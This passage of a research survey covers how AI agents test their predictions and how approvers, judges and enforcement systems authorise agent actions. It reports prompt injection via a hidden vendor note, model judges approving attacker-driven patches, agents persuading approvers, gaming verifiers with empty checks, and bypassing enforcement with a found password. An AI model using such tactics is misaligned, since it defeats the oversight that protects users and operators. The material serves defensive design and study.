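A better safeguard is to test the prediction on a case where it should fail. Wang and colleagues did this by injecting faults during development. Their agent had written that a drawer counted as open if the handle had moved more than 0.05 m. When they pushed the drawer back, it remained open by about 0.055 m, so the prediction still passed. The agent then raised the threshold to 0.10 m.

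A failed prediction could trigger a recovery only if at least five of its failure verdicts had been checked and 80% were right. Of 42 predictions, only one met this standard in ordinary trials, because the robots rarely failed at the points where predictions were checked. Injecting faults raised the number to 13. In tests where a drawer or similar part moved back after the robot had confirmed the step, the full system succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 11% for programs without the predictions.

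The trial cases must be able to show that the prediction is wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 programs that agents had written to judge solutions, all of which imposed unjustified requirements. For eight of them, the agent had tested the program only on solutions that met those requirements, so the tests could not reveal the mistake.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes a test that checks whether an agent's harness blocks access to a file outside its workspace. The test passes if the file's contents never reach the model, but that would also happen if the file-reading tool were broken. A second test, called a positive control, checks that the tool works under the same conditions. If the control fails, the original pass doesn't count.

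Finally, the agent may make no prediction. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that agents' test files contain more statements that print values than statements that check them. When an agent only prints a value, it sees the result without having said what it should be. In the ARC-AGI-3 system *Kepler* (2026), gaps in the agent's predictions can let a mistaken plan continue.

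### ANTE's belief block and verifier

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, train coding agents to write a prediction in a fixed format before every action. The agent repairs a software repository by viewing files, editing them and running commands. Each message contains its reasoning, a belief block and one command. The belief block has three entries:

- a one-sentence summary of what the agent has established and what is still broken;
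- a forecast of the result of any check the command runs (PASS, FAIL or NA, meaning no clear result) and of whether the command will exit without an error;
- a decision, TRUST or ABSTAIN, on whether the agent stands by the forecast.

An agent that abstains still writes a forecast and runs the command. In one example, the agent has written a script to reproduce a bug in the web library aiohttp. It forecasts FAIL with a clean exit because the bug is still there, and it abstains.

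The forecast has so few possible values that ordinary code, called the verifier, can score it. The verifier first classifies the command as a check (running a test or reproduction script) or a non-check (viewing, searching or editing). After the command runs, the verifier reads the actual result from the output. The agent's own scripts must print the verdict on their final line, so that the verifier doesn't need a language model to interpret their output.

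The verifier does not evaluate whether a script tests the right thing, so an agent could still write an empty check. Hidden tests that the agent can't access determine whether it has completed the task, which limits what it could gain from an empty check.

An agent could also forecast NA and then write the command so obscurely that the verifier finds no result. To guard against this, Ge and colleagues never give a correct NA the reward for trusting a forecast, and they count a trusted NA as wrong if the verifier does find a result.

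Coverage remains low for the most informative part of the forecast, with only 13.1% of steps in the training data producing a PASS or FAIL that the verifier could read. Nothing checks the summary, and the forecast does not identify which part of the summary it tests. A wrong forecast therefore shows that the agent has misunderstood something, but the agent must work out what.

### Two training stages and credit by forecast

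In the first stage, the model imitates 12,500 successful runs by stronger models on 6,729 repository tasks. Ge and colleagues replaced the forecasts in these runs with the actual results, changing 59,212 of the check entries, and marked every check ABSTAIN by rule. The model thus learns the format from forecasts written with hindsight, some of which nobody could have made at the time.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes eight attempts at each task and receives a reward when the hidden tests pass. A separate training signal makes the model more likely to forecast the outcome that occurred when it faces that situation. A further reward depends on whether the model was right to trust its forecast.

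Common forms of this training give every step in an attempt the same credit. In one successful run on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent made an edit at step 30 that broke two tests, then removed it at step 41, and both steps received the same credit from the task reward.

ANTE adjusts the credit by comparing steps with the same forecast, even if they come from different attempts and different points in the task. For each conclusive step, it adds up the trust rewards from that step to the end of the attempt. It compares this total with the average for all steps with the same forecast, and with the average for those that also have the same trust decision. It then uses the mean of the two differences to adjust the step's credit.

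In a worked example by Ge and colleagues, the agent forecast FAIL at four steps, whose totals were 0.01, 0.03, −0.1025 and −0.0125, averaging about −0.019. The agent trusted the forecast at the second and fourth steps, which averaged about 0.009. The second step's total therefore exceeded the average of all four steps by 0.049 and the average of the two trusted steps by 0.021, and the mean of these differences is 0.035. ANTE rescales such differences before adding them to the credit for the whole attempt.

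Grouping steps by their forecast avoids the need to find identical situations in different attempts, which rarely occur in a large repository. But two steps with the same forecast may have little else in common, such as a first attempt to reproduce a bug and a final run of the full test suite.

### When to trust a forecast

Let *a* be the reward for a trusted forecast that comes true and *g* the penalty for one that doesn't. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, trusting it earns on average

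p·a − (1 − p)·g.

This is positive when p > g / (a + g). To put the threshold at a chosen accuracy *q*, the designer sets

g = a·q / (1 − q).

Then a + g = a / (1 − q), and the threshold g / (a + g) equals q. With a = 1 and q = 0.75, the penalty g is 3. On average, trusting a forecast that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and trusting one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

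If abstaining is free, the agent can avoid every penalty by never trusting a forecast. ANTE therefore charges a fixed cost *k* for abstaining. Trusting is now the better choice when p·a − (1 − p)·g > −k, or

p > q − k / (a + g).

With k = 0.2 in the same example, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70. At that threshold, the average loss from trusting is 0.2, the same as the loss from abstaining.

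ANTE's actual values are a = 0.05, g = 0.0625 and k = 0.02. They imply q ≈ 0.56, but trusting a forecast beats abstaining once its chance of being correct exceeds about 38%. The threshold is this low because Ge and colleagues wanted the agent to stop abstaining every time, as it had learned to do in the first stage, before its forecasts became accurate. "Trust" can therefore be weak evidence that a forecast is correct, and a harness should not skip a check because of it. The threshold rises to 68% for forecasts that a command will exit with an error, because these earn nothing when correct.

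*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for answering questions. A model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for mistakes. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula yields 3.)

Models imperfectly follow instructions to answer only above a given confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, without any such instruction, answered when its confidence was above about 39%. When given explicit thresholds, it followed them but gave its own confidence too little weight.

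The wording of a task can also override good judgment. Agents in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) declined unanswerable questions when asked directly, but answered them when shown a professional-looking panel of indicators, even a fabricated one. A small model trained on 540 synthetic examples about dice, coins and timers learned to abstain from stock and cryptocurrency forecasts, but did so less reliably when the form of the prompt changed. ANTE's agents might likewise lose their learned caution in an unfamiliar harness.

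### What the forecasts added

Ge and colleagues compared ANTE with two agents trained on the same runs and by the same basic method. The reactive agent wrote only its reasoning and commands, while the memory agent also wrote the summary. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters:

| Agent | 7B | 14B | 32B |
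|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reactive | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Memory | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| ANTE without trust rewards or step credit | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| ANTE, choosing actions by forecast | 28.6 | 48.6 | 57.8 |

The untrained 32B model solved 25.0%, so most of the improvement to 57.2% came from training that the reactive agent also received. The belief block and its rewards account for the remaining 6.2 points. The block made little difference after imitation alone, when ANTE solved 46.4% and the reactive agent 45.8%. Asking a model to write forecasts may therefore achieve little unless the model also learns from the results.

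The experiment removed the trust rewards and step credit together, so it can't separate their effects. Performance fell by 3 points at 32B. The standard errors at that size were 1.1 points for ANTE and 0.6 for the reactive agent, but they come from repeated evaluations of one trained model each, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The 32B model's forecast accuracy on conclusive steps rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning. The checks the agent ran and the success rate of its repairs were also changing, so some of the forecasts may have become easier. In the training data, 63% of the definite forecasts were PASS, so always predicting a pass would have predicted the check correctly more than half the time.

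In the last row of the table, the agent uses the forecasts to choose actions. Whenever it abstains or forecasts FAIL, it generates three alternatives. The harness scores each candidate 3 for PASS, 1 for NA and 0 for FAIL, adds 1 for a clean exit, and runs the candidate with the highest score. This method used 1.31 times as many tokens as a single attempt at 7B, and 1.6 times as many on average over four settings. Making four complete attempts used about 4.1 times as many. At 32B, the gain was only 0.6 points.

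The scoring favours actions that the agent expects to succeed, which can conflict with finding out what is wrong. In one Django task, the winning candidate was a command to run a script that reproduced a bug the agent had not yet fixed, with a forecast of PASS. The script failed, which confirmed the bug. The same command with the correct forecast would have scored three points less.

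## Choosing between making progress and testing a belief

An action can advance the task, test a belief, or both. Doubling the connection pool does both, because it may make the service fast again and its result counts for or against the belief that the pool is too small. Reading the metric for how long requests wait for a connection doesn't speed up the service, but it helps identify the cause. Ge and colleagues call ANTE's checking steps "epistemic" and its working steps "pragmatic". An agent choosing between actions also needs to know how much each would contribute to either aim.

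### Expected information gain

The likelihood ratio measures how much one particular result teaches. Before acting, the agent doesn't know which result it will get, so it has to average over the possibilities. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, based such an average on Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a statement with probability p,

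H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the agent is certain. Expected information gain is the entropy of the belief now minus its average entropy after the result. An equivalent form, which Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, also uses, is easier to calculate:

expected information gain = H(result) − average H(result, if the agent knew whether the belief was true).

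The second term removes uncertainty unrelated to the belief. For example, a coin toss is unpredictable, but its outcome gives no information about the pool.

With the belief at 0.6, the agent predicts that doubling the pool will bring the response time below 500 ms with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The entropy of that result is 0.958 bits. If the agent knew the cause, the entropy would average 0.6 × H(0.9) + 0.4 × H(0.2) = 0.570 bits. Doubling the pool therefore gives the agent about 0.39 bits of information about the cause. Dividing the slow results into two bands, as in the earlier table, would raise this to 0.45 bits.

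Suppose the waiting time is high with probability 0.95 if the pool is the cause and 0.1 if it is not. By the same calculation, reading the metric yields about 0.61 bits without changing anything in the system. A high reading would raise the belief to 0.93, and a low one would lower it to 0.08. After a high reading, doubling the pool would yield only another 0.11 bits, so the agent would do it mainly to fix the service.

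Language models ask better questions when a program calculates the expected information gain of each candidate question for them. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) derives the probabilities for this calculation from the model's own predictions and chooses the question with the highest expected gain. This method beat prompting alone at 20 Questions and at working out users' preferences.

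Training can teach a model this skill, but studies differ on whether it transfers to new tasks. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded a model for information gain in Twenty Questions and found that it also improved on a benchmark of clinical dialogues. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian agent that chooses questions in this way, but found no transfer to tasks left out of training.

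### When a test is worth its cost

Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. An agent with a task to finish needs the value of information, which is how much the outcome is expected to improve if the agent learns a result before choosing an action. A test is worth running if this value is greater than what the agent loses by running it.

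Suppose the only alternative to doubling the pool is rewriting a slow query, and that starting with the wrong fix prolongs the slowdown by 60 minutes. If the agent's belief that the pool is the cause is at 0.6, it would start with the pool and lose an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes. If it reads the metric first and follows the result, it chooses the wrong fix only when the reading is misleading. The chance that the pool is not the cause but the reading is high is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the chance that the pool is the cause but the reading is low is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The average loss falls to 0.07 × 60 = 4.2 minutes, so the reading saves 19.8 minutes, not counting the time it takes. If it takes one minute, the agent should read the metric first.

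If the belief instead starts at 0.97, a low reading would reduce it only to 0.64, and the agent would still double the pool. The reading yields 0.09 bits of information but has no value, because neither result would change the decision. With these numbers, the metric is worth reading only if the belief is between about 0.10 and 0.95.

The calculation assumes that every lost minute matters equally. For risk-averse decision-makers, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two other measures of the value of information: the increase in expected utility, and the most one should pay for the information. It advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across decisions.

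Agents can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask a user for clarification. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. Across four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also counts what the agent would learn by acting, since a user may correct a wrong action. An agent that ignored this would overestimate the advantage of asking over acting.

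Models barely distinguish useful facts from useless ones without a calculation of whether each fact could change the best plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator, modelled on human replies, had facts that were missing from the records. An optimisation program did this calculation for each fact. In a task about blending candy, the true price of maltose changes the best blend, but the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit without changing the blend, so asking about the syrup price is pointless.

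Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with similar-sounding ones that made no difference. The three models that regularly asked questions had learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the useless ones before submitting a first plan. This small preference for useful facts disappeared on the larger tasks. The rules caused part of the difficulty, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects and ignored general ones such as "any other constraints?".

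The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about planning shared rides, knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself, but it did once the agent knew the other missing facts. An agent that valued each question separately would have seen no reason to ask about the limit.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models take into account the reward they lose by checking. In its simplest game, one box contains a prize worth 1. The agent may check boxes before committing to one, but each check multiplies the reward by a factor γ below 1. With two boxes, a single check reveals where the prize is, so checking earns γ. Committing at once to the likelier box earns p on average, where p is the probability that it contains the prize, so committing at once is better when p > γ.

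Ding and colleagues apply this rule to three boxes, where it can fail because a check that finds an empty box still leaves two candidates. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and γ is 0.35, an agent following the rule checks first and earns about 0.23 on average, but it would earn 0.34 on average by committing at once. The small model Qwen3-8B followed the rule in 94% of games when its prompt included the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. The model could therefore apply the rule when given the probabilities, but its choices were not necessarily the best.

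Their more realistic task was to load a data file whose format the agent could partly guess from its name. The agent could test its guess first or just run the code. Even after reinforcement learning, it always tested first, regardless of the relative penalties for the two actions. When a separate predictor supplied probabilities for the formats, the agent adapted to the penalties. The average reward after training rose slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

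### Expected free energy

Calculating the value of information means working out what the agent would do after every possible result. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, instead gives each action a score that combines progress and learning. This score is the expected free energy, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest one. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, express it in a form equivalent to

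G(action) = −E[log P*(observation)] − expected information gain.

P* is a distribution that gives higher probability to observations the agent prefers, and E is the average over the observations it expects. The first term is low when the agent expects observations it prefers.

Suppose the operations agent assigns a preference of 0.9 to a fast response and 0.1 to a slow one. Looking one step ahead and using base-2 logarithms, doubling the pool scores 1.36 − 0.39 = 0.97. Reading the metric, which leaves the response slow for now, scores 3.32 − 0.61 = 2.71. The agent chooses the action with the lower score, so it doubles the pool at once, even though reading first was better when calculated in minutes. It would read first only if its preference for a fast response were below about 0.56.

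*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) sets out a newer form that divides the information gain into two parts. The first is about the current state of the world, such as whether requests are queuing, and the second is about how the world works, such as how the response time depends on the pool size.

The main criticism is about where the information term comes from. Supporters of active inference argue that curiosity follows from the general principle of minimising free energy and doesn't have to be added by hand. Millidge and colleagues extended the standard free-energy formula to future observations and obtained an information term with the opposite sign, which would make an agent explore as little as possible. Subtracting the information gain from their formula gives the expected free energy, so they conclude that the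 drive to explore is built into its definition. They don't dispute that this drive can be useful.

Wei explains that the best policy for a POMDP needs no separate reward for information because it already accounts for how the agent will use later observations. Expected free energy instead evaluates plans in open loop, as if the agent would not update its beliefs along the way, and the information term helps by partly making up for this. But the term rewards information even when the agent can't use it, so it can distract the agent from its task. For example, at a belief of 0.97, the term would still add 0.09 bits for the metric.

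*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) likewise finds that, under idealised conditions, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not beyond. A recursive version can maximise reward over longer periods.

### The outcome-aware planner

Some actions are too dangerous to consider, however much progress or information they promise. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, describes a planner that uses a world model to rule them out:

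1. It simulates each candidate action for several steps, with the action at the first step and none afterwards.
2. It discards every candidate predicted to break a safety condition at any step.
3. If no candidate remains, it defers the decision.
4. Otherwise, it chooses the candidate with the highest predicted goal value, with a bonus for reaching the goal.

For the connection pool, the safety condition might be a limit on the database server's memory use. Memory use might not rise until after the new connections open, so simulating only the first step could miss the danger.

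The simulation must also treat the action as an intervention. A model trained on past records usually receives the action as one more input, and has to learn from examples that setting the pool to 100 connections makes it 100. Madapathi's correction removes this source of error. The model first predicts the next state as if the agent did nothing, then the planner overwrites the variables that the action sets, and the model continues from there. The correction is exact in Madapathi's experiments, where an action takes effect at the next step and influences other variables only through the system's normal behaviour. It requires the designer to know which variables each action sets.

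Madapathi tested the planner on artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. The safety condition always concerned a variable that other variables influenced, so the planner had to predict indirect effects. In a quarter of the episodes, every candidate was unsafe and the right choice was to defer.

The study compared three general-purpose neural networks with a causal model, which learns a separate mechanism for each variable and which variables influence it. The table shows excess safety violations on a scale where 0 is the result of planning with the true system and 1 the result of assuming that actions have no effect. For the general-purpose networks, it gives the best result in each column:

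| World model | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one | 20 variables, action sets two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Causal model of the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best general network, with correction | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best general network, without correction | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal model of learned internal variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

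Causal structure helped when the model used the same variables that the agent observed and set. Each action in the training data changed only one variable, but the causal model could combine separately learned mechanisms to predict the effect of setting two. With 10 variables and single-variable actions, its lead over the best corrected network was within the noise. The lead was larger with 20 variables, but Madapathi tested only two systems of that size.

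The same structure made planning worse when the model had to learn its own internal variables. Training did not ensure that an action on, say, the third observed variable changed the matching internal variable.

An earlier version of the study reported that the causal model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer network. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the causal model had learned no causal links. The test had mainly shown that the Transformer performed poorly on action values outside its training range.

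Even a causal model given the true links scored 0.24 and 0.34 on single-variable actions. The remaining errors came from noisy observations and imperfectly learned mechanisms, and the planner doesn't account for uncertainty. It also ranks actions without considering the information they would provide, so it would not choose to read the waiting-time metric. When it defers, it doesn't look for a test that could show whether a rejected action is safe. The experiments did not include language models.

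### Tests that are slow and cannot be undone

The operations agent can read a metric in a minute and restore the old pool size soon after a failed test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where computers can often check a candidate solution immediately and at negligible cost, with biomedical research, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A slow test also takes up equipment and time that the agent could have used for other tests.

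*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated greenhouse. An agent has one year and four compartments to find the most profitable growing policy, a combination of six settings such as temperature and hours of artificial light. Each crop takes 180 days. The agent can't change a crop's policy after planting, and stopping early destroys the crop. Sensors provide noisy readings during growth, but the agent learns the profit only at harvest. At the end of the year, the agent recommends a policy, and the benchmark scores it on three years of weather the agent has not seen.

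Ding and Feng ran three low-cost language models on 48 unseen sites, each with its own hidden plant variety and greenhouse characteristics. They compared the language models with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one. Their version maximises expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting worse results as zero. A policy whose result is uncertain can score well on this measure, so the method also does some exploration.

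The models' campaigns split in two after the first planting. One branch could read the sensors during growth, and the other saw only the totals at harvest. The table shows average profit in euros per square metre:

| Method | Recommendation before any experiment | With sensor readings | With harvest totals only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bayesian optimisation | – | 33.62 | 34.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 30.38 |
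| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 28.31 |
| Standard grower setting, no experiments | 29.34 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

After a year of experiments, the language models had only roughly matched the standard setting. The optimiser had two advantages over them, since it started from that setting and used a statistical model tuned on other sites. It also improved more on its starting point, by 4.28 euros compared with 1.27 to 2.65 euros for the language models.

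The models' choices of starting policy and experiments probably limited their profits more than their interpretation of the results did. When Ding and Feng gave the evidence from the models' campaigns to the optimiser's final recommendation procedure, average profit rose by at most 1.67 euros for any model.

Sensor readings did not improve any method's result. In 94% to 100% of the campaigns with sensor access, the language models planted no new crop until they had harvested the first ones. In one campaign, DeepSeek planted two compartments on day 0, checked the crops' growth regularly, and left the other two compartments empty until day 180. On day 150, it explained the wait: "Let the baseline crops finish their 180-day cycle so totals are released". By the time it planted again, it had the actual profits. The earlier readings could have changed a decision only if the agent had planted the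 empty compartments mid-season or stopped a failing crop. The models stopped a crop only once across all the campaigns.

However, planting mid-season might not have helped much. The optimiser planted two compartments then, using a forecast based on the sensor readings, but gained nothing. Ding and Feng suggest that the harvest totals already contained most of the information needed for the next planting. Waiting could be a greater disadvantage in a task where early readings predicted the outcome better.

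The size of the optimiser's lead depends on the simulator, which failed a check against temperature and humidity records from real greenhouses. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchange between neighbouring spaces on 16 sites, the optimiser's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 5.23 to 2.19 euros, and MiMo moved slightly ahead. Prior knowledge also mattered a lot. In an eight-site pilot, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser without the grower setting or the tuned model scored 7.30 euros below the standard setting.

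## Authorising an action, and how long an approval stays valid

After an agent chooses an action, an approver outside the agent's own reasoning decides whether the action may run. The approver can err by stopping a sound action (a false block) or by allowing a harmful one (an unsafe pass). A correct approval can also become an unsafe pass if conditions change before the action runs.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

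Language models judge an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated actions that a user presented in a fresh conversation with how they rated actions they had just produced, or that the conversation made look like their own work. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed an attacker's hidden instructions when the patch appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

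The bias also made ratings less informative. In a fresh conversation, the model about 99% of the time scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed. When the model rated its patch in the same response, this fell to 89%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, so the position of the action in the conversation seems to cause most of the bias. A second copy of the model in a fresh conversation would avoid this bias, though it may still make the same mistakes as the agent.

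An agent can also talk its approver into a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model judge that approves commands from the coding agent Claude Code. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Adding these made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. It would therefore be safer to give an approver the agent's beliefs as entries it can check against the record than as an argument.

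In *Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents*, Kim (2025) builds an agent called the Structured Cognitive Loop, which separates proposing an action from approving it. The language model proposes an action and cites the stored facts that support it. A separate controller checks the preconditions, looks for earlier identical calls, and then approves or defers the action.

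Kim compared the loop with four prompt-based agents, including ReAct, on 360 episodes each. The tasks were to choose a destination by temperature, to send an email only if the recipient was in the contacts, and to generate an image only if a condition held. The loop succeeded in 86.3% of episodes, compared with 70.5% to 76.8% for the other agents. It made 0.47 redundant tool calls per episode, while the others made 0.89 to 1.12.

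The loop also had a structured memory, which contributed to these results. On the travel task, success was 78.6% without the controller and 80.1% without the memory. The 86.3% figure covers all three tasks, so comparing it with these two doesn't show exactly how much each part added. The tasks also suited a controller that checks explicit conditions.

Even so, the controller approves an unnecessary action in Kim's own worked example. The user wants a drawing of the weather only if none of the other instructions apply. One does, so the agent books a flight to Miami. It then proposes the drawing as well, and the controller approves it as an optional extra. Separating the roles doesn't prevent this error if the approver doesn't have the condition that rules the action out.

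### What the approver needs to see

Many approval prompts show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and links 31 of them to uninformative prompts. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

For the connection pool, the engineer would need to see:

- the action in a standard form: set the maximum from 50 to 100 connections;
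- its predicted effect: a response time below 500 ms within ten minutes, and up to twice as many connections on the database server;
- the beliefs behind it: the pool is too small (probability 0.6), and the server has room for more connections;
- whether anyone can undo it: yes, by restoring the old setting.

Prompts often omit the last item. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that tool vendors should show it, because people under time pressure tend to click through familiar prompts.

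*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the display matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

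Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
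| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The summary's further benefit could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the summary.

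The volunteers always saw correct summaries. In a separate test, the software that would produce these summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the summaries shown to reviewers would omit some violations.

### Fixed rules, model judges and people

Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what their designers anticipated. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that deterministic rules can still be wrong or incomplete. A model judge can assess unforeseen cases, but it takes longer and may lack context. *AgentTrust* (2026) measured this trade-off on 630 scenarios, first with rules alone and then with a model judge reviewing everything the rules had not blocked.

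The table lists its results alongside those for Claude Code's judge and for people. The studies used different actions, so only the two *AgentTrust* rows are directly comparable.

| Approver | What it can assess | Delay | Unsafe passes | False blocks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules alone (*AgentTrust*) | Cases covered by a rule | 2 ms | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Rules and a model judge (*AgentTrust*) | Unforeseen cases too, given enough context | 1.6 s when the judge runs | 0.3% | 4.8% |
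| Claude Code's rules and judge (Anthropic) | Whether the user authorised the action | – | 17% | 0.4% |
| People with a log and summary (Hossain and colleagues) | Whatever the display makes clear | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 14.2% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history.

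Other comparisons of rules with model judges have mixed results. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. It found no significant difference in task success between these rules and a model judge, but runs with the judge took 74% longer. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a guard based on an editable policy tree reviewed each normal task in 1.33 seconds, while a model judge took 4.80 seconds. Both stopped every attack, but agents completed 79.7% of normal tasks with the policy tree and 89.1% with the judge.

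People do badly when they have to approve many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while the model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

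*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in real code reviews. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their requests for changes fell by half. Better code could explain part of this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers every action can be less safe than sending them fewer, because reviewers tire.

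This favours reserving people's attention for actions that are hard to undo. Claude Code's rules allow read-only actions and edits to project files, which are easy to review with version control. The judge checks most other actions, and a person takes over after it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

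### Faramesh

An approver's decision has no force if the agent can reach the tool by another route. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a system that makes execution depend on the decision:

1. Faramesh converts the proposal to a canonical form, with fixed fields for the actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact and context. "Deploy the payments service to production" and a structured command to "release" the same service produce the same form. The agent's explanation is left out.
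2. It computes a hash of the form, a short fingerprint that changes if the action changes.
3. It evaluates the action A under the current policy P and system state S. The result, Eval(A, P, S), is PERMIT, DEFER or DENY, and the same inputs always give the same result. If the policy is missing or the evaluation fails, the result is DENY.
4. It adds the decision to a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one.
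5. If the decision is DEFER, the action waits, for example for a person's approval. This approval does not release the action directly. It becomes part of S, and Faramesh evaluates the action again.
6. If the decision is PERMIT, Faramesh issues a signed certificate tied to the action's hash, the policy version and the state. The tool refuses to run without it.

The second evaluation uses the current rules, including any that someone tightened while the engineer was considering the request. In Fatmi's example, the system first defers an email, then denies it when evaluating it under a stricter policy or a changed state.

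The canonical form has to be unambiguous. For the pool, it should state the new size, because "double the pool" would mean 100 connections the first time it is run and 200 the second.

The median decision took 2.24 ms, and 95% took less than 9.61 ms. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and neither did any of 10,000 attempts to reuse a certificate for a different action. However, Fatmi reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid certificate. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but this doesn't fully explain why some attempts ran without a valid certificate when none succeeded in the other two tests.

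These tests measure enforcement, not the quality of the policy, so they do not show how often the policy would block safe ordinary actions or allow unsafe ones. Enforcement also depends on every tool requiring the certificate. An agent that finds an administrator's password could bypass the check by logging in to the database directly.

Faramesh's canonical form has no field for the beliefs behind an action. Its policy can depend on the system's state, but Faramesh denies the action if a fact the policy requires is missing. This caution can block an action that would be right whatever the missing fact turned out to be.

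### Completion-aware authorisation

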